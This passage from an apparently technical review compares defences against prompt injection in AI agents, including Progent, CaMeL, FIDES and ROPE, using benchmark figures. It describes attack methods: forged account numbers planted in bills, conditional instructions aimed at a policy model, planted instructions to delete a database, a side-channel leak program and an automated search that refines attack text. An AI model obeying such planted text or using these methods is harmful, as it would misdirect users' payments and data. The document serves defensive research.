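| Task Shield | has no fixed limits | a model, at every step |
| Conseca | no | nothing to decide |
| DRIFT | yes | a model, or the user if the model objects |
| Intent graph | only through the guardian | a model |
| ClawGuard | only for single calls | the user |
| Progent | yes | the approver, after the solver's check |

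The criticism of Conseca's verification is fair. Conseca enforces its policies with code, but has no code to verify that a policy suits the request. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that users or experts review the written reasons for a policy, and leave automatic verification to future work. Progent has the same gap, because its solver only compares later policies with earlier ones.

The claim about monotonic confinement is wrong for Conseca, because its policy never changes during a task. *A*(*P*ⱼ) = *A*(*P*ᵢ) for any two steps, so the permitted set can't grow. Conseca doesn't need a solver to check this because it has no revisions to compare. Progent adds a way to keep the guarantee while allowing updates, which matters for requests like Alice's to-do list.

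Both criticisms apply to DRIFT. When its validator accepts a departure from the plan, the new call joins the plan, and no code checks what else the change permits. If the model makes a mistake, DRIFT loosens its limits without human approval. Its validator has one advantage over Progent's policy model, because it judges departures without reading the tool result.

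## Defences that track where each argument came from

Most of the limits described so far check an argument's value but not where it came from. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay the bill in `bill.txt`. A Progent rule can restrict the recipient to a certain account number, but it can't require the number to come from the user rather than the file. The policy model has to copy the number from the bill, so if an attacker has edited the file, the rule will contain the attacker's account number.

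Other defences record where each value came from and use that record to decide whether a call may run. The hard part is keeping the record accurate while a language model handles the data.

### A program written before the agent opens the file

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on a proposal by Willison to split the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task and sees only the user's request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the bill, a simplified version would be:

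```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = ask_quarantined("Find the account and amount", bill)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds further checks to CaMeL, describes how the original system runs such a program:

1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the request, before any model has read the bill.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
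3. The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount. The interpreter stores them as tagged variables, and the privileged model never sees them.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the call, its arguments and their tags. The function returns "allow" or "deny".

If an attacker adds a line to the bill asking for the user's bank statements by email, the attack fails because the program has no step that sends email. But the program does have a payment step, and the attacker can change the account number it uses without changing the program, either by replacing the number in the bill or by misleading the quarantined model into returning a different one.

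The tags show that the recipient came from the file, so a strict policy can deny the payment. The same policy would also block payment of a legitimate bill, because that account number comes from the file too. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL handles this by asking the user, whom an attacker can also try to deceive.

CaMeL's main result is on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model, where it solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

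### Labels that leave the plan open

A program written in advance can't handle Alice's to-do list, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the agent's usual loop, in which it chooses each step as it goes.

FIDES gives every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

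T ⊔ U = U

The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ana and Ben may read the bill, and Ben and Carla may read a bank statement, only Ben may read a summary of both.

The conversation with the model has a label too. Once the model reads untrusted text, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every call the model then proposes. One policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call is trusted. Another allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

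With these rules alone, an agent that opened the bill could no longer pay anyone. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. The agent can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable. It can also read the variable's contents, but that makes the conversation untrusted.

To pay the bill, the agent can have the quarantined model extract the account number, then pass the variable containing it to the payment tool. The conversation stays trusted, so the outcome depends on whether the policy also checks the recipient's label. FIDES blocks both the honest bill and the forged one if the policy checks that label, but otherwise the agent can pay both. Costa and colleagues say a policy can require trusted arguments where necessary, but the policies in their experiments don't check arguments.

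They tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The task totals here combine their results for the four suites:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attack, of 97 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | about 79 | 152 |
| ordinary, with labels and policy checks | about 40 | 0 |
| FIDES, policy checks off | about 59 | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks on | about 50 | 0 |

The policy checks alone stopped the attacks, and hiding text in variables recovered about a quarter of the tasks lost to the checks. Costa and colleagues reviewed the successful attacks by hand and excluded some, including actions that their policies permit, such as Slack messages without links. The zeros therefore mean only that no attack violated the policies, not that every attack failed.

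*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the user can endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. For a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Endorsing the bill is riskier than approving its payment, because the approval covers one account number and one amount that the user can see, while the endorsement makes all the text in the file trusted, including any instruction an attacker has hidden in it.

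### Matching sensitive arguments to trusted text

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, take a simpler approach. Their system, published in August 2026, lets the agent read everything and doesn't follow data through the model. It checks only whether the sensitive arguments of a call appear in text that the user has reason to trust. There are three kinds of trusted text:

| Trusted text | Example |
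|---|---|
| the user's request and identity | an account number the user typed |
| content from a source the user named | an email that the platform has authenticated as Alice's |
| the user's own records | the bank's log of past payments |

The developers first list every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with its sensitive arguments, and give each of those arguments a default rule. For example, a payment's recipient must appear in the request or in content from a named source. At the start of a task, a language model called the router reads the request and trusted account details, but no tool results, and adjusts the rules where the task requires it. Ordinary code then checks each call.

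A value *v* passes only if it occurs whole in some trusted text *c*. This means that the characters immediately before and after *v* in *c*, if any, can't be letters, digits or any of `. _ @ + - :`. For example, `alice` doesn't pass just because a trusted text contains `malice`. Taken literally, the definition would also reject an email address at the end of a sentence, because a full stop follows it.

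ROPE doesn't trust the account number in `bill.txt`, even though the user named the file, because a file is a single block of text that anyone may have written in. In an almost identical test task, a user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The agent downloads the bill and tries to pay 1,810 to the account on it, but ROPE blocks the payment because the account number appears nowhere else.

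The user could get the bill paid by typing the account number into the request, or by naming the supplier as the source if the supplier sent the number in an authenticated email. Even then, the default rules for payments cover only the recipient, so planted text could still change the amount.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues tested ROPE mainly on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to revise its plan as it reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results against fixed attacks were:

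| Defence | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 53.3% | 37.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| ROPE | 45.0% | 0.3% |

Across four agent models, attacks succeeded against ROPE between 0.2% and 0.3% of the time, and attacks optimised against it succeeded only slightly more often. CaMeL's fixed programs are poorly suited to AgentDyn, but CaMeL also failed all 22 tasks whose requests specify every detail, so open-ended requests can't be the only reason for its score of zero.

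Another experiment, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, shows why the rules need to depend on the request. ROPE's clean utility was 36.7% and its ASR was 0.3%. Requiring every sensitive value to appear in the request halved clean utility to 18.3%. Accepting any value the agent had found anywhere kept clean utility at 35.0% but raised the ASR to 30.6%.

ROPE's lead depends heavily on its router, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agents. With three cheaper routers, clean utility fell to between 20.0% and 23.3%, not far above DRIFT's 18.3% with the same agent. The ASR rose to as much as 5.8% because the cheaper routers loosened more of the default rules. Ignoring all such changes brought the ASR back to zero but reduced clean utility to between 15.0% and 18.3%. On three AgentDojo suites, where requests tend to be more specific, ROPE had no clear advantage over Progent or DRIFT.

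Most of ROPE's failures without an attack resemble the electricity bill case. ROPE refused at least one call in 96 failed runs, and in 83 of those runs the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

### The same bill defeats several systems

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite with its policy checks on and off. They ran each of the 16 user tasks three times without an attack, and planned three runs of each attack case. Some of the attack runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did:

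| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The fixed program stopped nearly every attack even with the checks off. Garby and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the attack cases need a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. Turning on the checks stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half.

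That is far below the 77% reported for CaMeL on the whole benchmark. The models differ and 16 tasks is a small sample, but the choice of suite probably matters too. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads. It does in 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks, but in only 4 of the 60 tasks in the other two suites.

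One banking task requires the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. With the checks off, CaMeL's privileged model twice wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction named. Although the file could not change the program, its contents determined which actions the program took, and both attacks succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which is allowed to mark certain untrusted values as trusted when it writes its plan. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 runs that had no attack. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. If Randori had not been allowed to mark the file's data as trusted, it would have blocked both attacks, but it could not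 have paid the legitimate bill either.

CaMeL's developers found the same failure in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model. In the only other attack that succeeded in those tests, the agent quoted a review promoting a particular hotel, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a success for the attacker. FIDES and another system, TACIT, encountered the same case. Garby and colleagues conclude that four independent systems have reached the limit of what tracking provenance can do.

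The bill case is the strongest evidence for this, although only Randori and CaMeL fail in exactly that way. An honest account number and a forged one both come from the file, so a defence needs evidence other than provenance to tell them apart, such as a past payment or a user who recognises the number. The hotel case partly reflects how AgentDojo scores attacks.

### Someone has to assign the labels

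All these systems depend on correct labels, but AgentDojo doesn't supply any. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. This gives a clear baseline, but it relies on knowing where the attacks are, which a company deploying an agent wouldn't know. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

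A single tool result may also need several labels. In a list of bank transactions, the bank generates the amounts and dates, but the person sending the money writes the subject line. An order history mixes the user's order numbers with product descriptions written by sellers. If a tool returns such a result as one block of text, the defence has to distrust all of it or risk trusting text written by an attacker.

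The agent can also contaminate a trusted source. If it saves the account number from a forged bill in the user's list of payees, a later payment to that account could pass a check against the user's records. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that ROPE prevents this if every value written to a trusted record has passed a check at least as strict as any later check that relies on it. Developers have to find all the tools that can write to such records.

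Labels can get lost inside the system as well. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a similar problem between agents. If one agent puts a value from a file into its instructions to another, the second treats the value as part of a trusted request. The paper proposes forbidding those instructions from depending on any tool result.

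### Information that escapes through decisions

Labels work best when data moves directly, as when an agent copies a number from a file into a payment. Information can also leak through a decision, which is one kind of side channel. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's bill only if the bank balance is above 1,000. The payment reveals that the balance is above that amount, even though the supplier never receives the balance itself.

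Costa and colleagues exclude leaks through decisions from FIDES's guarantee, along with leaks through timing or the size of network messages. Preventing leaks through decisions would in practice mean blocking every call with a publicly visible effect once an agent had read anything secret.

CaMeL does track decisions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Their example works roughly like this:

```
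rich = True
flag = True
if balance > threshold: flag = False
if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `flag` becomes false and the fourth line never changes `rich`. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a line that depends on a secret changes it, so `rich` still counts as public and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the outsider can learn which side of the threshold the balance is on. An attacker who can only edit files doesn't write CaMeL's programs, so the leak would need a program that already had this structure.

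CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its interpreter doesn't track. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may leak one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's developers demonstrated another leak through errors that an attacker can trigger.

Garby and colleagues responded by designing LLMbda, a language for agents, and proving in Lean that secrets can't affect public results except through whether a program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that runs Randori, but the developer still has to label the data correctly and put the right checks on the tools.

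### What Progent could gain, and what its monitor can't see

If Progent tracked where each argument came from, a rule could require a payment's recipient to come from the user's request or the landlord's authenticated email. The policy model could write this rule before the agent read anything, so planted text couldn't influence it. The solver can currently accept a later policy update that names an attacker's account as a narrowing of the policy, but with this rule in place, such an update would not be enough to get the payment through.

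Narisetty and colleagues note that developers would have to rewrite an agent for CaMeL or adopt FIDES's planner, whereas Progent's proxy leaves the agent's code unchanged. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's restricted Python keeps features that make programs hard to check, and recommends a smaller language designed for security. ROPE could fit around an existing agent more easily than CaMeL or FIDES, but it needs platforms such as email services and banks to report who wrote each piece of data.

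A monitor like Progent's proxy can observe the model's input and the calls it makes, but not how the model used the bill, the request and any other text to produce an account number. If the number appears in only one of those texts, the monitor can infer where it came from. But if the model adds up two amounts or rewords an event's title, the result matches none of them. Such rewording accounted for 10 of the 96 failed runs in which ROPE refused a call.

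A value can also match a trusted source even when an attacker determined the choice. Suppose the user has previously paid both the landlord and a former flatmate, and text planted in the bill causes the model to pay the flatmate. A rule that accepts any account in the user's records would allow the payment. Ma, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ROPE checks whether a value appears in a trusted source, not why the agent selected it.

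The monitor could avoid this mistake by treating everything the model writes after reading the bill as untrusted. Costa and colleagues did this with the ordinary agent, which then completed about 40 tasks instead of 79. CaMeL can be more precise because its planning model never reads the bill, and code carries the account number from the file to the payment. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether a monitor could be this precise without access to the model's internal workings.

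## How well Progent does against fixed attacks

Progent stops nearly all of the fixed attacks in the two standard benchmarks. In the main tests by Shi and colleagues, it lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. GPT-4o was both the agent model and the policy model, and Progent accepted every policy expansion. On AgentDojo, a generic policy also allowed read-only tools in advance.

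### AgentDojo compared with simpler defences

The current paper compares Progent with AgentDojo's tool filter, with delimiters around untrusted text, and with three detectors: a classifier from Protect AI, DataSentinel and Llama Prompt Guard 2. It plots utility in charts and reports that Progent largely preserved it. The August 2025 version, which tested only the first of these detectors, also printed the numbers:

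| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 67.4% | 25.9% |
| delimiters | 73.2% | 60.4% | 23.8% |
| tool filter | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
| Protect AI detector | 37.1% | 18.1% | 7.6% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |

The tool filter is the closest competitor, letting through 53 of the 629 attacks compared with 14 for Progent. The gap was widest in the banking suite, where 22 attacks got past the filter and 4 got past Progent, which can restrict a payment's recipient.

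Without an attack, the agent completed 64 of the 97 user tasks with the filter and 74 with Progent. Progent did better partly because it can add permissions during a task, which the filter can't do. Under attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with the filter (388) than with Progent (385).

The detector stops the whole run when it raises an alarm. The agent completed only 36 tasks when there was no attack, so the detector evidently raised many false alarms. It also missed 48 attacks, 38 of them in the Workspace suite.

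Progent raised utility under attack by about eight percentage points. Shi and colleagues explain that blocking the attacker's task lets the agent concentrate on the user's. Utility rose only in some suites. In Workspace, the agent completed the user's task in 145 of 240 attack cases, up from 87, and it also improved in Travel. In Banking it fell from 114 to 98 of 144 cases, and it fell slightly in Slack, so in those two suites the policies prevented more of the user's tasks than they saved.

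### Which attacks count towards the 1.0%

Between the August 2025 version and the current one, the reported ASR fell from 2.2% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 7.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The current version adds the approver and the solver's check on policy updates, but these can't explain the lower rates, because Progent accepted every expansion. Shi and colleagues also removed the priority numbers that let one rule override another, but these probably mattered little for rules that a model writes for a single task.

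A change to the test could explain the whole improvement on AgentDojo. The current paper leaves out two of the Travel suite's injection tasks, in which planted text is meant to make the agent choose one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues consider these attacks outside their threat model. They also argue that an attacker who controls a hotel's information doesn't need prompt injection, since changing that information would mislead a person too.

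The August percentages fit AgentDojo's original set of 629 attack cases. Of the 14 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 8 were in Travel. Each injection task there is paired with 20 user tasks, so leaving out two of them removes 40 cases:

| | Successful attacks | Attack cases | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | 14 | 629 | 2.2% |
| Same results without the two tasks, if all 8 Travel successes came from them | 6 | 589 | 1.0% |

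We can't tell from the published rates whether all eight came from those tasks. But the second row matches the current result exactly, so the lower rate is only weak evidence that Progent itself became safer.

The exclusion makes sense in a test of limits on tool calls. If a user asks for a good hotel, a policy has no basis for allowing one hotel and blocking another. The 1.0% rate therefore covers only attacks that such limits could in principle stop. A user who wants to know how often planted text will influence the agent's work would also need results for the excluded tasks.

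Shi and colleagues also corrected the scores for one Slack injection task by hand. AgentDojo's code for this task counts the attack as a success if the attacker's tool call appears in the record of the run, even if the call failed. Calls that Progent blocks still appear in that record, so the automatic scoring would count them as successful attacks.

The correction is justified, but its effect could be large relative to the result. The task is paired with 21 user tasks, which make up 3.6% of the remaining 589 cases. Without the correction, the ASR could in the worst case have been several times higher. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) handles the same problem more transparently in its own tests by reporting AgentDojo's score next to a second one, which counts an attack as unsuccessful if the policy denied every identifiable call that served the attacker's goal. Readers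 can then see how much the correction changes the score.

### Malicious tools that look useful

The two excluded tasks do not affect the ASB results, and the undefended rate on ASB is the same in both versions of the paper. The fall from 7.3% to 3.9% therefore looks like a real improvement. Changes to the policy model's instructions are one possible cause.

On ASB, where an attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool, the August version tested five ways of wording the planted instruction, with 400 cases each:

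| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.5% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| delimiters | 72.3% | 71.5% | 73.1% |
| repeating the user's request | 72.0% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| telling the agent to ignore other commands | 76.8% | 60.9% | 66.6% |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 71.0% | 68.6% | 7.3% |

The defences that only change the prompt barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR). With Progent, the ASR stayed between 6.8% and 7.8% for all five wordings of the attacker's instruction. This small spread suggests that Progent's failures depended little on how the instruction was phrased.

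Most of the failures came from attack tools that the policy model had permitted because they looked legitimate. Suppose an investment agent has one tool for fetching market data and another that claims to check the data for errors. A policy model could reasonably allow both. If the second tool is malicious, Progent's enforcement code lets the attack through even though the code works correctly, because the policy allows the tool.

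Shi and colleagues also tried handwritten rules that allowed only trusted tools. The ASR fell to zero, and the agent completed about as many tasks under attack as it did with the model's rules. The zero shows that the enforcement code works, but it follows from the set-up, since the attacker's tool is never on the trusted list. Writing such rules also requires the developer to know in advance which tools to trust. A developer who knows this could remove the other tools instead, although a fixed list still helps if someone may install more later.

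The August version includes another test of a hand-written rule, on EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about health records by writing code to query a patient database. EHRAgent consults a store of earlier examples as it works, and an attack called AgentPoison plants instructions there to make the agent delete the database. Shi and colleagues treated the functions the code can call as tools. They banned the function that deletes a database and another that runs arbitrary database commands, since ordinary questions need neither.

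The ban stopped every deletion and slightly reduced the share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly. After a block, the agent could rewrite its code and still answer the user's question. This is a good reason to ban irreversible actions that an agent's users never need. One fixed rule covered every task, so the result provides little evidence about the harder problem of deciding which payments or emails a particular request justifies.

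### Other models and agent frameworks

Shi and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with other models as the agent. The rows from August include the two hotel tasks, and the others don't:

| Agent model | Version of the paper | ASR without defence | ASR with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | current | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | current | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | current | 4.8% | 0.3% |
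| o3-mini | August 2025 | 34.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | August 2025 | 7.2% | 1.0% |

Progent cut the number of successful attacks by between 86% and 97% in each case. The number prevented per 100 attempts varied much more by model. It was about 39 with GPT-4o but only about 6 with Claude Sonnet 4. In the August tests without attacks, o3-mini completed the same number of tasks with and without Progent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 81 with Progent and 85 without it. All four lost tasks were in Workspace.

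Meta-SecAlign-70B is trained to ignore planted instructions, so this row shows that training and external limits can work together. Without Progent, the attacks in this test succeeded against the model 4.8% of the time, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The 4.8% therefore understates how vulnerable the model is to a determined attacker, who would leave Progent with far more to block than this test did.

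These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks almost completely, as GPT-5.2 did in Shavit's small live trial. A near-zero ASR for such a model with Progent would be almost no evidence that Progent works. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that a defence can easily achieve a low ASR on fixed attacks.

The results might have depended on AgentDojo's own agent, which is a simple loop, so Shi and colleagues also ran the benchmark's tasks in LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenHands and AutoGen. They report that Progent was effective in all four. The AutoGen setup uses a team of agents, so one may read the planted text and another may act on it, but a policy that checks every tool call still applies whichever agent the attacker misled.

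### Reruns by other groups

Other groups have also measured Progent against fixed attacks, usually to compare it with their own systems. They found attack success rates above 1.0% when a model wrote the rules, and their results for task completion vary widely.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran Progent's released code on all 629 attack cases, and 24 attacks (3.8%) succeeded. The agent completed 53.6% of tasks under attack and 60.8% without an attack, well below the 76.3% in the August version. These runs used an adapter to connect Progent to the benchmark, so they don't exactly repeat the original experiment. They also kept the two hotel tasks. If they used AgentDojo's own scoring for the Slack task, some of the 24 successes may be calls that Progent blocked.

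Narisetty and colleagues tested a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy model. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three suites, paired them with all the injection tasks, and averaged three runs:

| Suite | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
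| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent still stopped most attacks, but the agent finished far fewer tasks. In Workspace it finished about half as many, with no gain in security, because the model never carried out an attack there even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues examined one such case and found that the agent had read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. The drop in completed tasks in Slack and Workspace is consistent with a small policy model leaving out permissions the tasks need, as the weaker policy models did in the August version.

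Handwritten rules did better in *Bounded Agents* (2026), which compared Progent with the paper's own system. No attack succeeded against either system in the suites that could be tested. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of Workspace tasks with Progent, slightly more than with the other system.

### A comparison based on recorded runs

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) ran the largest independent comparison in *Agent-Sentry*, testing Progent against their own defence of the same name. Agent-Sentry uses records of past runs to learn which actions, and which sources for their arguments, are normal for an agent. It then checks sensitive values against a list of known values, and a language model judges the calls that remain unclear.

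Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs instead of running live agents. They gave the defence the tool calls from each run in their original order and noted which it would allow. A legitimate run counted as preserved only if the defence blocked none of its calls. An attack counted as blocked if the defence stopped the harmful call or an earlier one.

One set of recordings has 670 runs of tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The other has 5,380 runs of a much wider range of tasks that a language model generated for the same seven agents. The generated requests more often include important details, such as an account number, which the agent usually has to find for itself in the benchmark tasks.

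| System | Legitimate runs preserved, benchmark tasks | Attacks blocked, benchmark tasks | Legitimate runs preserved, wider set | Attacks blocked, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, fixed policies | 93.7% | 88.4% | 69.2% | 97.7% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier, new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, runs it had already seen | 95.1% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 94.4% |

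The recordings include only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended agent, so subtracting the 88.4% block rate from 100% doesn't give the ASR. It gives the share of those attacks that Progent missed, 11.6%. If 39.9% of all attacks succeed against an undefended agent, as they did against GPT-4o, that would correspond to an ASR of about 4.6%. By the same measure, Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo result means that Progent blocked about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

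On new runs, Agent-Sentry blocked more attacks than Progent but interrupted more legitimate work. It beat Progent on both measures only in the last row, where Sequeira and colleagues tested it on the same runs they had used to build it. They conclude that Agent-Sentry is better on both measures for the benchmark tasks. They consider this test fair because Progent's policies also draw on full knowledge of each agent's tools and data, but knowing the tools is less of an advantage than having seen the test runs.

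Replay has the same weakness here as in Shavit's tests, because a live agent might have found a way around a block, either to finish the user's task or to carry out the attack.

The choice of policies matters even more. Sequeira and colleagues gave Progent one fixed policy per agent. They used the released policies for the four AgentDojo agents, wrote their own for the other three, and then updated the lists of permitted and forbidden values for the wider set. No model wrote rules for the user's request or revised them during the task. The comparison therefore tests Progent's enforcement code with generic rules and leaves out the part of the system that adapts to each request.

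Their explanation for the 69.2% illustrates the difference. In some Workspace tasks, the user asks the agent to email a certain colleague. In others, the user only wants a calendar event deleted, and the attacker tries to get an email sent to that same colleague. A fixed list of recipients must either include the address, which lets the attack through, or leave it out, which blocks the legitimate emails. A policy written for each request avoids this problem because it would permit the address when the user asks for the email, and would have no rule for sending email when the user only wants to delete an event.

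## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence

The attack texts in AgentDojo and ASB target the agent model. They weren't designed to get past Progent, and they don't change when they fail. A real attacker may know that Progent is running, or may keep rewriting the text until it works.

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on making agents resistant to prompt injection, distinguishes two kinds of attacker that researchers call adaptive. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the agent and its defence work and tailors its text to them. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries text on the target repeatedly and uses the results to improve it. The strongest attacks by Nasr and colleagues combined both approaches, but most adaptive tests of Progent use only one.

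### What there is to attack when the last check is code

To beat a filter, an attacker needs text that the filter lets through and the agent obeys. Progent's last check is ordinary code, which no wording can persuade. For an attack that needs one harmful call, two things have to happen:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent tries the call) × P(policy permits the call, given that the agent tries it)

Fixed attacks mainly affect the first factor. An attacker can try to raise the second by misleading the policy model into adding a permission or keeping a loose rule.

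If a new rule needs approval, the attacker also has to persuade the approver to accept it. A note on a bill saying that the supplier has changed banks would give the user a plausible reason to accept a new account number. Or the attacker can leave the rules alone and choose a goal that the agent can reach with calls the rules already allow.

The agent model and the policy model often read the same planted text, which makes the attacker's job harder. A blunt order may make the agent act but also lead the policy model to detect the attack, while milder text that gets past the policy model may be too weak to make the agent act.

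### The developers' own attacks

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Shi and colleagues tested three texts aimed at the policy model. The first was an instruction never to update the rules, the second was a general request to permit more tools and arguments, and the third named the exact tools the attacker's goal required. GPT-4o was both the agent model and the policy model, and updates took effect without a solver's check or anyone's approval.

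| Suite | Ordinary attack | "Don't update" | General request for wider rules | Request naming the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 2.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Slack | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Travel | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Workspace | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Overall | 2.2% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Shi and colleagues call the increases marginal, which is fair for the overall figures but not for the banking suite, where successful attacks rose from 4 to 18 of 144. Each overall figure is also for an attacker who uses the same wording in every suite. An attacker who used the most successful wording in each suite would have succeeded in 39 of 629 cases, or 6.2%, nearly three times the rate of the ordinary attack.

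No banking attack succeeded with the text that discouraged updates, which is puzzling. In the separate experiment with updates off, 14 of 144 ordinary banking attacks succeeded, and text that stopped the updates should have had a similar effect. The policy model may have ignored the request. The text also warned that new information might be harmful, which could have made either model more careful.

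Those 14 successes also make it hard to estimate how much an approver would have helped. An approver that rejected every expansion would have blocked any permissions added by planted text during the task, but not those the first policy had already granted. The published figures don't show which kind of permission the 18 successful banking attacks used.

The current version of the paper keeps the general request for wider rules and adds two other attacks. One is a conditional instruction that tells the policy model to allow all tools and gives any other model a different order. This lets the attacker target each model separately even though both read the same text. The other is AgentVigil, an automated search that several of Progent's developers helped build. It repeatedly mutates attack texts and keeps the promising ones.

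Shi and colleagues again report only marginal increases. Narisetty and colleagues report rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary attack. The approver again accepted every expansion, so the rates were low mostly because the attacks seldom got GPT-4o to write a harmful rule.

### A search that learns from each attempt

Handwritten attacks depend on the writer's guesses about what will work. AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026 and have since revised, automates this guessing. It takes simulated tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the harder benchmark used to test ROPE, and generates new attack texts for each combination of agent and defence.

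AutoDojo's attacker can plant text in something the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and can replace that text after each attempt. The only feedback is how many times the attack worked, which someone diverting payments could learn by counting the payments that arrive. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running, but knows from published research how the main families of defence tend to behave. In PIPETTE's terms, this attacker is iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive.

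Because different users may ask the agent to read the same review or bill, AutoDojo scores each text *x* over a set *C* of user tasks that all lead to it:

*S*(*x*) = the number of tasks in *C* in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading *x*

The search for a good text then runs as follows:

1. AutoDojo tests a few texts from earlier attacks and ranks them by score.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the five best texts and their scores. It proposes reasons why some did better than others, and guesses what kind of defence is running.
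3. The same model writes one new text, usually by changing part of a leading text or combining two. If recent attempts have stalled, it has to switch strategy.
4. The agent runs with the new text in place and its defence switched on, and AutoDojo adds the text and its score to the ranking.

Steps 2 to 4 run six times for each of the attacker's goals, and AutoDojo returns the best text it has written.

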